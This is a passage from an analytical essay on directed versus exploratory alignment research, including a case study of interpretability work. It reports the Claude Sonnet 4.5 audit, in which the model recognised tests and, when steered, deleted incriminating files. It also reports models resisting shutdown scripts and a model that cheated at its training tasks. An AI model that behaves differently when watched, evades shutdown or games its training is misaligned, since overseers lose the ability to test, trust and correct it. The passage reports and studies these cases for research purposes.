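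The gain could be smaller if a slowdown also delayed alignment research, for example by stopping researchers from studying the newest models. Such a restriction would hinder theoretical work less, so a pause could favour it. But if a sequence of tasks will take 25 years, a two-year delay makes a difference only if the deadline would otherwise have fallen between 23 and 25 years from now.

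## The reply that alignment's target is not yet known

Directed research has done much better in the comparison so far, but only on the assumption that it has the right target. Many defenders of exploratory work reply that alignment researchers can't yet make this assumption because their field is preparadigmatic, meaning that its members don't yet agree on its central problems, methods and standards of success.

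The argument starts from the premise that a directed project needs a specification of its problem, precise enough for a researcher to work on it and to tell when she has solved it. Alignment researchers have written many specifications, but any of them may be wrong, in the sense that solving the stated problem would not make advanced AI systems any more likely to do what people intend. A project aimed at the wrong problem loses its advantage over one chosen out of curiosity.

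Most people would accept that a specification can be wrong. They disagree about how likely that is and how much it would help the case for undirected research.

### What exactly is unknown

Researchers who say that the target is unknown can mean different things. Sometimes they mean only that nobody knows the solution, which is true of all research. Andrew Wiles's work on Fermat's last theorem was highly directed, even though he started without a proof. He knew what a proof had to establish and which other conjecture implied the theorem.

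A field can also know what success would be without knowing which subproblems lead to it. Computer scientists can state exactly the P versus NP problem, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. They have also stated many related questions that look easier but seem to be hard for the same reasons. A researcher could spend years on one of these without getting any closer to solving the main problem.

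In the hardest case, nobody can say what would count as success. The definition of alignment doesn't settle whose intentions count when developers and users disagree, or what evidence would show that a system will behave well where nobody can check. Engineers face a milder version of this problem. A mechanical engineer commenting on an alignment post recalled that the bottleneck in developing something like a surgical robot is usually working out the requirements, such as which tools it must hold and how far it must move. If the requirements are wrong, even the best design that meets them won't be the right one.

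The reply is right only if researchers don't know what the subproblems are or what would count as success. Not knowing the solution doesn't support the reply, because directed research exists to find it.

### Kuhn and the maturity of a science

The idea of a preparadigmatic field comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists in a mature field work within a paradigm, a body of accepted theory and model solutions that teaches them which problems are worth solving and what a solution looks like. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools disagree about its foundations and have trouble building on each other's work.

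In the 1970s, Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn drew on Kuhn to explain when outside goals can usefully steer a science. Their "finalization thesis", as Mayntz and Schimank (1998) describe it in *Linking Theory and Practice*, holds that outside pressure does harm before a field has a paradigm and while it is still working one out, because people who think about applications too early get in the way of building a theory. Once the theory is mature, scientists can take it in several directions that are equally interesting scientifically, and practical demands help them choose.

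If this is right, funders who insist on solutions to alignment now may be delaying the theory that would make solutions possible. But the evidence for the thesis is mixed. The thesis was first based on historical studies of physics and chemistry. According to Mayntz and Schimank, later studies of energy research, environmental science and cancer research supported its basic insights but modified them so much that the thesis was no longer clearly defined. Philosophers have also questioned whether any theory is ever complete in the sense the thesis requires.

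Scholars know little about steering in general. Gläser and Laudel (2016), in *Governing Science*, reviewed studies of how policy and funding change what scientists discover, and found that few had looked at the content of the research. The interview studies in their review suggest that researchers who depend on grants move towards mainstream, low-risk and applied topics. They also have trouble changing topic, because reviewers favour applicants with a record in the area, and some quietly use money from an existing grant to start something new. This is a worry for any field that may have the wrong target, because its funding could keep researchers working on that target after they had begun to doubt it.

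Even if the finalization thesis is true, it supports a much weaker conclusion than that of the serendipity argument. It implies that scientists in an immature field should follow that field's own questions, which supports exploratory research within that field but not work on compilers or pure mathematics. It also doesn't imply that the immature phase will end quickly. Standard examples of that phase, including mechanics before Newton and genetics before the discovery of DNA's structure, lasted for decades or longer. A field with a deadline may have to pursue practical goals before it is ready for them.

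### Whether Apollo or biology is a better guide

Some alignment researchers think their colleagues rely on Kuhn too much. They point out that his account rests mainly on case studies and mostly concerns sciences such as physics, whose members want to understand the world and may disagree about what counts as understanding it. Alignment researchers want to build an advanced AI system that is good for people, and they agree much more about this end than about the means. These critics think the Apollo programme is a better model. Its engineers had a goal that anyone could state, putting people on the Moon, and they divided the problem into parts and solved each one.

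The comparison is a good answer to the claim that directed work has to wait for a paradigm, but Apollo's engineers knew far more about their target than alignment researchers do. The physics was well established, they could test most parts before a flight, and anyone could tell whether the astronauts had come home. Even so, NASA took until 1962, a year after President Kennedy announced the goal, to decide that a small craft would descend from lunar orbit while the main one stayed above. Engineers could hardly design the lander before then. Apollo is strong evidence that people can direct research at a problem they don't know how to solve, but weak evidence about a problem with no agreed test of success. Alignment may be such a problem, because it includes behaviour that nobody can check.

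Others argue from biology that a young science gains more from experiment and engineering than from trying to clarify its basic concepts. In the 1940s and 1950s, several theorists tried to work out heredity from first principles. The mathematician John von Neumann reasoned that organisms must pass on information in digital form, but scientists needed X-ray images to discover the structure of DNA. Defenders of theory reply that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger argued in 1944 that the hereditary molecule must be a crystal without a repeating pattern, and that James Watson and Francis Crick both credited him with guiding their search. They also cite neuroscience, where many researchers feel they barely understand the brain despite a century of increasingly detailed data.

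Both sides of this dispute can accept that Watson and Crick had a definite target, the structure of one molecule. Until shortly before then, many biologists had expected the hereditary material to be protein, so a well-funded programme to find its structure might easily have studied the wrong substance. They changed their minds mainly because of experiments. This history supports the claim that a whole field can aim at the wrong thing, but it also suggests that researchers can correct their aim without waiting for a general theory. Alignment researchers can find a target this way more easily now than when the field began, because they have capable AI systems to experiment on.

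### Working on parts of an unknown route

In *So you want to make marginal progress*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth uses a story to show how good directed work can be wasted. Some friends are planning a drive to a hotel in Los Angeles in the days before online maps, and one of them, Alice, is choosing the main route. Until she has chosen, the others can easily waste their time on the rest of the journey, because directions from one highway to the hotel are no use if Alice chooses another. They can help only by working on something that will fit most of the routes she might pick.

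Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, objected that many fields, such as medicine, mechanical engineering and computer chess, have no such bottleneck, and that most work in them consists of small improvements that combine easily. Wentworth answered that people in those fields have already solved the hard central problem. He considers it extremely obvious that alignment will change paradigm before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and he expects that most work on today's subproblems won't survive the change. Greenblatt thought that AI systems might be able to take over the research before then. Wentworth replied that people can't safely hand it over until they can recognise research that looks good but won't apply to much more capable systems.

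The two men disagree about how likely today's specifications are to be right, and neither has data to settle it. But Wentworth's position allows for some directed work. One commenter suggested that a friend who thinks there is a 65% chance that Alice will choose a particular highway can sensibly plan for that highway. Wentworth agreed, and said the difficult case is when there are a huge number of possible routes and nobody knows what they are.

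Even in the difficult case, he advises aiming at something. Suppose, for illustration, that a subproblem matters for 30% of the possible targets, and that a project on it succeeds half as often as a normal directed project, or 2.5% of the time, because the subproblem is so general. The project's chance of helping is then 0.75%, compared with 0.5% for an exploratory project. A researcher who doubts every specification may therefore do better to look for what the specifications have in common than to give up on a target.

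### How sure of the target a researcher needs to be

A short calculation shows how much doubt the case for directed research can absorb. Let q be the probability that the specification is right, d the success rate of a directed project with the right target, and u the success rate of an undirected one. If work on a wrong target yields nothing, a directed project has a chance qd of succeeding, and it beats the undirected project when

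q > u / d.

With the illustrative figures, a directed project beats an exploratory one if the specification has more than a 10% chance of being right, because 0.5% divided by 5% is 10%. It beats a distant undirected project if that chance is more than 2%.

| Chance that the specification is right (illustrative figures) | Directed project succeeds | Exploratory project succeeds | Distant undirected project succeeds |
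|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Doubt about the target reduces the advantage of directed research only by lowering the estimate of how well directed research does. Learning that a specification is probably wrong does not make a compiler project more likely to help with alignment. A funder who needed 693 distant projects for an even chance of one success still needs 693. Someone who moves from the serendipity argument to this reply is therefore now claiming that directed research also does badly, rather than that undirected research does well.

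The assumption that misdirected work yields nothing is generous to the reply, because directed research has lucky accidents of its own. The medical data gave no reason to think that scientists with a target make fewer unexpected findings. If s is the chance that a project with the wrong target happens to serve the right one, the threshold becomes

q > (u − s) / (d − s).

A failed attempt to align an AI system still involves studying AI systems, so it should be at least as likely to help as a distant project. Setting s at the same illustrative 0.1% lowers the threshold against exploratory work from 10% to about 8%. The threshold against distant undirected work, such as compiler research, falls to zero, so on these assumptions any chance that the specification is right makes the alignment attempt a better choice than compiler research.

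The threshold also depends on how long findings take to be used. If the deadline is five years away and both kinds of project have a median lag of three years, the threshold stays at 10%. But if exploratory findings have a median lag of 20 years, only about 4% of their uses arrive in time, and the threshold falls to about 0.6%. The reply therefore works best for exploratory research that developers could use quickly.

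The threshold is higher for a whole field than for one researcher, because directed projects that share a specification all fail if it is wrong. On the illustrative figures, a shared specification must have roughly a 40% chance of being right for directed work to do better than exploratory work across 100 projects, and a 12% chance across ten. This is a serious argument against a large field putting all its effort into one account of the problem, though the field can also reduce the danger by directing projects at several targets.

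The threshold depends entirely on the success rates. If exploratory projects succeeded 2% of the time, a single directed project would need a 40% chance of having the right target. Nobody has measured these rates for alignment, so the formula cannot show that directed research is better. But it does mean that a defender of exploration has to argue either that current specifications are very likely wrong or that exploratory projects succeed much more than 0.5% of the time, and calling the field preparadigmatic does not establish either claim.

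### Exploration that finds the target

The strongest version of the reply is that exploratory work might show researchers what they should be trying to solve, and so raise q for every later directed project. The calculation leaves out this possible benefit, which is separate from the chance of solving alignment by luck.

*Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (Adam Shimi, 2022) makes a case of this kind. Shimi wouldn't bet on any of the alignment proposals of the time, but he thought the field was making progress because science usually advances through ideas that turn out to be partly right. Copernicus's astronomy, for example, at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's. Researchers in computational complexity learned more by asking why some problems are hard than by waiting for clean solutions. Shimi judges alignment research the same way. He disagreed with how the Alignment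 Research Center stated the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, and with each proposed solution, but he valued how the problem pushed people to either solve it or explain why it was impossible or missed the point.

These examples share a weakness with the histories of medicine, since they start from ideas that worked. One commenter on the post remarked that plenty of garbage also looks like garbage at first. The commenter also raised the fixed-goal objection, writing that ideas "need to be useful for this", and wanted examples of odd ideas that people had while working on a problem and that solved it. Shimi's alignment examples do at least come from people who were trying to solve alignment, so they support tolerance for imperfect attempts at the problem but give little support to unrelated work.

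*Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* proposes judging such attempts by whether they are likely to lead to a better paradigm, as well as by whether they are making progress. In a conversation recounted in the post, Wentworth said that his own work on natural abstractions, which concerns concepts that different minds might share, was not the right paradigm but would probably produce one closer to it. He guessed that the right one was perhaps three paradigms away. The post contrasts this with AI control, which aims to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may not be aligned. Its author recalled an online argument in which Greenblatt thought that control offered practical progress and Wentworth doubted that it would lead to new paradigms. The author was unsure of the details, and Greenblatt did not remember the exchange. Greenblatt said that he mainly expected control to help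 people get a huge amount of useful work out of AI, some of which might then help align superintelligent systems.

Wentworth's guess of three paradigms shows how demanding this route could be. If each change independently has a 50% chance of happening before the deadline, the chance that all three do is 12.5%. These odds are made up, but a long chain of discoveries is likely to be completed only if each step is very likely.

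The value of finding the target can nevertheless be large. Suppose a field can afford 11 more projects. It can direct all of them at its present target, or it can run one exploratory project first and direct the other ten at whatever then seems right. Let t be the chance that the exploratory project reveals the right target if the present one is wrong. Write D(n) = 1 − (1 − d)^n for the chance that at least one of n directed projects succeeds when the target is right. Ignoring the exploratory project's small chance of solving the problem itself, exploring first is better when

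t > [q / (1 − q)] × [D(11) − D(10)] / D(10).

With the illustrative 5% success rate, the last factor is about 0.075. The exploratory project then needs a 7.5% chance of finding the right target if the present one has an even chance of being right, less than 2% if the present one has a 20% chance, and 67% if the field is 90% sure of it. Few exploratory projects could reach 67%. Exploration is worthwhile when the field has good reason to doubt its target and enough money left to act on what it learns. One person choosing her last project before the deadline gains nothing from finding a target that nobody will have time to pursue.

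When time is short, waiting to learn the right target means fewer findings are used before the deadline. Suppose the deadline is five years away, directed findings have a median lag of three years, and the ten directed projects can't begin until the exploratory one finishes two years from now. The share of their uses that arrive in time falls from 74% to 50%. If there is an even chance that the present target is right, the exploratory project would need about a 52% chance of finding the right one to be worthwhile, compared with 8% if nobody had to wait. Running both kinds of work at once avoids most of this loss, although the early directed projects may have the wrong target.

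Directed work can also help find the target. If a team solves its stated problem and its AI system still misbehaves, the team learns that the specification was wrong, often more clearly than it would have from an open-ended study. A commenter on the paradigm post suggested that researchers ask whether the value of their work depends on being right about several things or comes largely from discovering where they are wrong. A directed project does well on that test if it would expose a mistaken assumption.

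Some exploration could also show that the target doesn't exist. Another commenter on Shimi's post pointed out that mathematicians and computer scientists have proved some problems in their fields unsolvable, such as finding a general formula in radicals for fifth-degree equations. A proof that some version of alignment is impossible would be very valuable, because it would stop researchers from pursuing that version and give developers a strong reason not to build systems that depend on it. Shimi later said he was open to such arguments.

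Anyone who defends exploration on these grounds is offering a theory of impact. They expect a particular kind of project to reveal which problem researchers should be solving, and they can compare projects by how likely each is to do so. Open-ended study of neural networks or of agency may do well in that comparison. Compiler research almost certainly will not, because it isn't about AI systems and would still have to change how people understand alignment.

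### Recognising a lucky result

Critics can also use ignorance of the target to argue against exploration, by asking how anyone would recognise a lucky solution to a problem nobody can specify. A researcher might find exactly what alignment needs and set it aside as a curiosity.

The philosopher Samantha Copeland offers a partial answer in *On Serendipity in Science* (2017). She argues that people can identify serendipity only in retrospect, once a valuable outcome has shown which earlier events mattered. John Cade noticed that lithium made guinea pigs lethargic, but this counted as a serendipitous discovery for psychiatry only after doctors had found that lithium treats mania. In the fairy tale that gave serendipity its name, three princes notice details along a road, and these become valuable when a man they meet later tells them he has lost his camel. A scientist can therefore make a lucky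 finding without knowing what it is for, as long as she thinks it interesting enough to record or pursue.

Many interesting observations, however, are never followed up. Copeland retells the case of two scientists, Kellner and Thomas, who noticed at almost the same time that the ears of their laboratory rabbits had gone floppy. Both thought this deserved a closer look. Thomas eventually investigated and discovered how the enzyme papain affects cartilage, while Kellner went on to other research. The obstacles in such cases include a shortage of rabbits, fixed ideas about cartilage, lack of time and a stronger interest in something else. Historians know about Kellner's missed chance only because Thomas made the discovery. Most missed chances leave no such trace, so nobody can count them.

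Copeland's account also strengthens the deadline objection, because the delay between a lucky finding and its use must then include the time people take to understand the problem it solves.

The threshold formula can include this. Let r be the chance that people recognise a lucky hit in time even though the field has the wrong specification, and assume that they always recognise one when the specification is right. An exploratory project then succeeds with probability u[q + (1 − q)r], and a directed project does better when

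q > ur / [d − u(1 − r)].

If researchers recognise every hit, the illustrative threshold is still 10%. It falls to about 5% if they recognise half, and to about 2% if they recognise one in five. If they recognise none, directed work is better however small the chance that its target is right, because exploratory work would then succeed only where the field already has the right specification, and directed work succeeds ten times as often there. Stressing how little anyone knows about alignment's target therefore weakens the case for relying on luck as well as the case for direction.

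Someone other than the finder can recognise what a finding is. Copeland describes how Albert Szent-Györgyi isolated a chemical he called hexuronic acid without knowing for certain that it was vitamin C. Joseph Svirbely, who had studied scurvy as a graduate student with Charles King, happened to join his laboratory in Hungary, and tests there confirmed that it was. Copeland concludes that science benefits from early publication and from communities whose members have varied backgrounds. But Svirbely could help because he came from a laboratory working on a specific problem. Likewise, if some alignment researchers work on definite problems, they make it more likely that someone will recognise their exploratory colleagues' lucky findings, even if several of those problems turn out to be the wrong ones.

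## What happened in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Much of their work is exploratory, but they study the same networks that alignment researchers want to control. People on both sides of the dispute have argued about this field specifically, and it now has some results that bear on their arguments.

### The demand for theories of impact

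In 2023 the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published a long critique of the reasons people gave for doing interpretability research. Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, had listed 20 ways it might reduce the risks from AI, and Segerie disagreed with most of them. A central hope was that researchers could look inside a model and catch it deceiving people. Segerie thought this was out of reach, since explaining how the small model GPT-2 chose between two names in a simple sentence had already taken a large and complicated diagram. He thought monitoring the reasoning that models write out in words would be easier. He also complained that the field had no clear end point and relied too much on serendipity.

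The alignment researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed. He called this the wrong way to reason about novel research, because breakthroughs open up uses that people can hardly imagine beforehand. For example, nobody could have described the applications of electricity before knowing what it was. He thought alignment researchers do too much backchaining (choosing work by reasoning back from the desired goal) and too little forward-chaining (following whatever line of inquiry now yields understanding), while most machine-learning researchers do the reverse. But he granted that, based on Segerie's figures, too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability.

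Segerie replied that this argument "proves too much". If nobody can foresee what a breakthrough will be good for, the same defence applies to every line of research, including those Ngo would reject. People therefore still have to compare research directions on their merits. This reply correctly answers the electricity example, and it is close to the fixed-goal objection.

But Ngo had also given a reason specific to interpretability, which he considered the best bet for a principled understanding of how neural networks learn. One commenter argued that anyone who wants such an understanding should work directly on mathematical theories of learning and use interpretability to find out where those theories fail. Ngo doubted that such theories could connect networks to the real world, and noted that an earlier one had been worse than useless for predicting the success of large networks. The two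 were now arguing about which kind of project was more likely to work, which is the sort of argument Segerie had asked for.

Segerie later said that some claims in his critique had become incorrect and that interpretability now seemed more feasible, though he still stood by the critique's priorities. His main reasons were sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal state into recognisable parts, and related methods for reading and changing concepts inside a model. In 2025, a reader pointed out that OpenAI researchers had used a sparse autoencoder on a model that had learned to cheat at its training tasks. The model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but a feature linked to a "toxic persona" was more active than in the original model. This fell well short of catching a deceptive AI, but it was more than Segerie had expected in 2023.

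### Sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The model represents more concepts than the list has numbers, so a single number rarely stands for one thing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite each list x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ.

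Here b is a constant, each d is a direction in the space of activations, known as a feature, and each f is a number, zero or above, that measures how active the feature is. In a standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ).

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

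Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on this technique, hoping it would make any activation readable. In December 2025 the team announced a change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and described parts of the earlier work as significant tactical errors. The team had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. New designs improved the score, but nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be, or what researchers could do with a somewhat better one.

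The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but practical tests showed this was largely false. Attempts to remove specific knowledge from a model also went poorly. Sparse autoencoders did, however, reveal things nobody had been looking for, such as features that track whether a model can recall any facts about a person or place. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the technique is good at suggesting hypotheses when researchers don't know what is going on, but does worse than much simpler methods when they already know which concept they want to detect or change.

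The work of 2024 had a stated purpose and a metric to improve, so it resembles a directed project with the wrong target more than curiosity going to waste. The team concluded that the technique was useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into it. This is one group's judgement of its own work, and the group had just decided to do something else. But researchers seldom publish unflattering accounts of their own projects, which makes this one more credible than most.

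### Proxy tasks and limits on exploration

The team previously aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now starts from a theory of impact, picks an intermediate goal that would help, and chooses a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a problem expected in future ones. The team considers a proxy task good if success would convince the researchers that they had made progress on the real goal. In one example, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it.

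Proxy tasks can also mislead. The team warns that a lie detector might score perfectly on a test by catching only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", and then miss a model that deceives strategically. The team also criticized the hidden-goal exercise because the investigators' data included some obviously suspicious training documents, so a clever text search could solve part of the problem.

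Under the new approach, researchers can still follow their curiosity, but they should start in a setting that is likely to matter under several views of the future, such as models that reason at length or real cases of troubling behaviour. Very small models such as GPT-2 Small don't qualify, because their quirks may not carry over. Researchers should also set a time limit. The team aims for a good signal within two weeks and advises against extending an exploration more than once without finding a proxy task. At the end, researchers should test what they have learned with a prediction that makes sense outside interpretability, for example that a certain change will make a model refuse to answer.

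Two junior researchers, supervised by members of the team, were studying why models make things up when they found by chance the features that track known people and places. In a test they had not planned, they artificially activated these features and found that they could make a model invent an answer instead of responding that it didn't know, or give that response to a question it could answer.

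A team can try 26 ideas in a year if it limits each to two weeks, but only about nine if each takes six weeks. The six-week projects would have to succeed about three times as often to produce as many results. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the team's evidence comes from its own experience. For instance, some members who searched through transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro found the work much less productive until they had a goal in mind.

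Google DeepMind also describes a group that does well without these limits. Jack Lindsey leads a team of five at Anthropic that picks an interesting question and experiments freely until it understands what is happening. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help before then. One of his projects began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers worked for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to the character. They arrived at measurable questions only after that, such as whether holding the model near that direction makes it harder for users to talk it into misbehaving. The Google DeepMind team accepts that the project might have failed if it had started with proxy tasks.

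The team attributes Lindsey's success to good research taste and early access to new models, where almost any investigation may find something. It doubts that most readers have either. Taste is hard to assess because people tend to credit it to whoever has succeeded. Access is a better explanation, and it fits the earlier point about nearness to the goal.

### The Sonnet 4.5 tests

The team's leading example of useful interpretability comes from Lindsey's group. In 2025, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour. One set contained 100 invented scenarios, each of which gave the model an incentive to do something wrong. The model misbehaved in none of them, but in over 80% it wrote that the situation looked like a test. Its good behaviour might therefore have depended on detecting that it was being tested.

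Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model and used it to compare a version from early in the last phase of training with the final one. Among the features that had grown most on the misalignment tests, one responded to false or suspicious content, another to machine-generated text and a third to discussions of AI safety. This suggested that the model's sense of being tested had become stronger during training, including in cases where the model didn't mention it.

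The researchers then tried to suppress that sense. If v is a direction in the activations that represents being in a test, they can replace each activation x with

x′ = x − αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. This is called steering. Ten of their directions were features from the sparse autoencoder. The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". For each pair, they subtracted the activations that the second prompt produced from those that the first produced, and used the difference as v.

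Steering with any of these directions made the model mention tests less often, and some also made it misbehave. In one scenario, the model could delete incriminating files during a maintenance window, when the deletion would leave no record. Normally it refused and explained why, but when steered it completed its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

| Test | Model wrote that it suspected a test | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, with steering |
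|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios with a temptation | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In Google DeepMind's retelling, the tests had been measuring the model's awareness of tests instead of its alignment, and steering revealed a misalignment rate of roughly 8%. Anthropic reported more cautiously that 8–9% was the highest result from 14 steering directions on one test, and that most directions gave 5% or less. Eight cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 15%, and picking the highest of several results tends to exaggerate the rate. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without any steering. Its rate on the sabotage test was over 40%, so the new model did far better there even with its awareness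 of tests suppressed. Anthropic concluded that this awareness explained some but not all of the apparent improvement.

Steering might also have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Any strong interference could damage a model's judgement, so the researchers steered along ten random features with the same strength as the chosen ones, and this produced no misaligned actions. A direction meant to represent tests might also contain something about ethics. The researchers couldn't rule this out, though nothing in the contrasting prompts refers to right or wrong. They also thought steering might have weakened the model's reasoning somewhat, because the model deleted the files without discussing whether it should.

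Even with these doubts, the finding mattered, because a developer that relied on the original score would have been overconfident about its model. But steering did not make the old tests trustworthy again. When Anthropic later released the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it withheld the full results of a similar set of tests because that model recognised them too, according to a passage from the model's system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

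### Where the tools came from

Lindsey's team needed a way to notice the problem and a way to act on it. The contrasting-prompt method closely resembles one that Nina Panickssery and colleagues published in 2024 in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, so it went from publication to use in a release audit in under two years. Sparse autoencoders, which a 2023 Anthropic paper made popular with interpretability researchers, took about as long. Both lags are shorter than the three-year median that the earlier illustrative calculations used for fast research.

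These methods did not come unexpectedly from unrelated fields. Panickssery's co-authors included alignment researchers, and they were looking for ways to change how models behave, although they weren't working on the Sonnet 4.5 problem. The work on sparse autoencoders was more exploratory, motivated by a general hope of understanding networks, but people could still foresee the use. The Google DeepMind team says that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that sparse autoencoders would make it easier to steer a model away from a concept such as being in a test. In the end, the team judged them no better for this than a single pair of prompts. They did help reveal that awareness of being tested was growing, and in a separate set of longer tests, one of their features was among the two directions with the broadest effects.

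A historian could go back further and find less directed work. In the 1990s, neuroscientists used the idea of describing a signal with a few entries from a large dictionary to explain how the brain processes images. About 30 years later, Anthropic used the same idea to audit chatbots. The historian's starting point therefore determines whether the history is about alignment researchers and a two-year lag or neuroscientists and a 30-year lag. The histories of medicines had the same weakness.

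Researchers had predicted for years that models would behave differently when tested, but according to the Google DeepMind team, nobody saw more than minor examples before 2025, so nobody could have tried a remedy on a real case much earlier. This supports a modest version of the forward-chaining view, in which a field builds general tools before the problems that need them appear. It gives less support to Ngo's claim that nobody can imagine beforehand how those tools will be used, because here people had imagined both the problem and the use.

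The final step was exploratory in spirit. By the Google DeepMind team's account, it began when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and the model then turned to blackmail more often. The system card describes the same work as an attempt to answer two stated questions about hidden awareness. Both accounts can be true, since scientists usually tidy up their reasoning before they publish. In either case the audit had a clear purpose, so this looks like what Yaqub calls Mertonian luck, where someone working on a defined problem solves it by an unexpected route.

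### What one success can show

The Sonnet 4.5 case shows that exploratory work inside the field can help with a named alignment problem, and can do so quickly when the researchers work for the company that has the problem. It is weak evidence of how often this happens. Lindsey's case became an example because it worked, and nobody has counted the explorations of other models that produced nothing useful.

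A single success is weak evidence of how often exploratory projects succeed. Suppose interpretability researchers had run 200 of them. The chance of at least one success would be 63% if each project had the 0.5% chance used earlier, and 98% if each had a 2% chance. Learning that at least one succeeded would therefore multiply the odds in favour of the higher rate by only 98/63, or about 1.6. With just 20 projects, it would multiply them by about 3.5. Without knowing how many projects failed, a reader can't tell which factor is closer to the truth.

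Directed work has also succeeded. Google DeepMind researchers investigated whether misalignment led Gemini 2.5 Pro to disable a script that would have shut it down mid-task. They started with the simplest method, reading the model's written reasoning, and saw that it was confused by instructions to finish the task and to allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model. One success of each kind doesn't show which approach succeeds more often.

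It is also unclear how much would have been lost without Lindsey's team. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a similar project, already under way outside Anthropic, which used models deliberately trained to act differently in tests. Others might therefore have soon discovered that steering could suppress models' awareness of being tested, though perhaps not in time for this release.

A fair comparison would need a list of every exploration and focused project a team started, written before anyone knew the results. Time limits would make the list easier to keep, because each exploration would have a start date and a deadline for deciding whether it had worked.

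### Newton, Darwin and Galileo

Ngo was sceptical of the new direction. He replied to the Google DeepMind team that talk of theories of change, and of work that produces useful results within ten years, steers people away from important science. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before coming up with their theories, and then to imagine that they had considered only plans they expected to work within ten years.

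Neither Newton nor Darwin could have made that prediction, and a ten-year limit would probably have put Darwin off, since he worked on his theory for about 20 years before publishing it. But a theory of impact for alignment only has to give a reason to expect that a discovery will affect alignment, which is much less than listing everything the discovery will change. Newton and Darwin were also chosen as examples because they succeeded, and neither faced a deadline.

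Ngo's reply is stronger where he distinguishes engineering from science. He complained that some people in AI safety no longer try to make models more aligned and work mainly on persuading politicians, while others do try, but through engineering. Ngo wants more science, meaning work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success would be recognisable in advance. He counted interpretability and the theory of agency as roughly the only two parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good. He thought the team's new approach was meant as engineering but might drift towards persuasion, since better tests can be used both to fix models and to convince politicians of the danger.

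Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, answered that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work, so people who think such work could be enough should lean towards it. He added that "engineering" in Ngo's sense includes much of what most people call science. He listed several engineering approaches that he thought could make the difference between catastrophe and safety, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning. Nanda largely agreed. He didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment, but he thought incremental work could greatly reduce the risk. In his view, a change of paradigm might reduce it even more, or might just waste a lot of time.

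Shah's argument has the same weakness as the histories of serendipity. If most progress comes from incremental work, that may be because most researchers do incremental work.

Ngo and Shah's real disagreement is about whether partial improvements will be enough. Ngo thinks relying on engineering means relying on luck and can easily do harm. Shah thinks any approach, including science, might backfire, but that engineering work taken together reduces the risk substantially. The Sonnet 4.5 case doesn't settle this. By Ngo's standard it was engineering, because the researchers only partly understood why steering worked, yet it began with the kind of curiosity he wants to protect.

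At a workshop that same month, David Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answered Nanda with a story about Venetian glass. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were making lenses for spectacles, an extremely useful product. A few years later Dutch spectacle-makers combined lenses into a spyglass. Galileo improved it in 1609 and showed Venice's senators how to spot ships long before they were visible to the naked eye, and the senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed his telescope at the sky, for which Bau saw no practical reason, and found moons around Jupiter.

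A reader called Davi objected that this made Galileo sound idly curious, when he had long wrestled with the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and rewrote a paragraph to mention the debate over whether the Earth goes round the Sun. With that correction, Galileo is an example of someone with a goal and a new instrument, which came from the practical work that Bau was contrasting with curiosity.

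Bau, however, was defending the study of intelligence itself rather than alignment. He thinks AI gives people their first chance to study a second kind of intelligence, and that they should ask what thinking is even if the answer has no practical use. Someone who values that knowledge for its own sake doesn't need the serendipity argument, and the fixed-goal objection doesn't apply to them.

### The case for complete understanding

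Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, which Nanda's team gave up. He accepts that open-ended exploration produces a disproportionate share of breakthroughs, but his case doesn't depend on unexpected discoveries, because he gives two reasons why full understanding would help with alignment.

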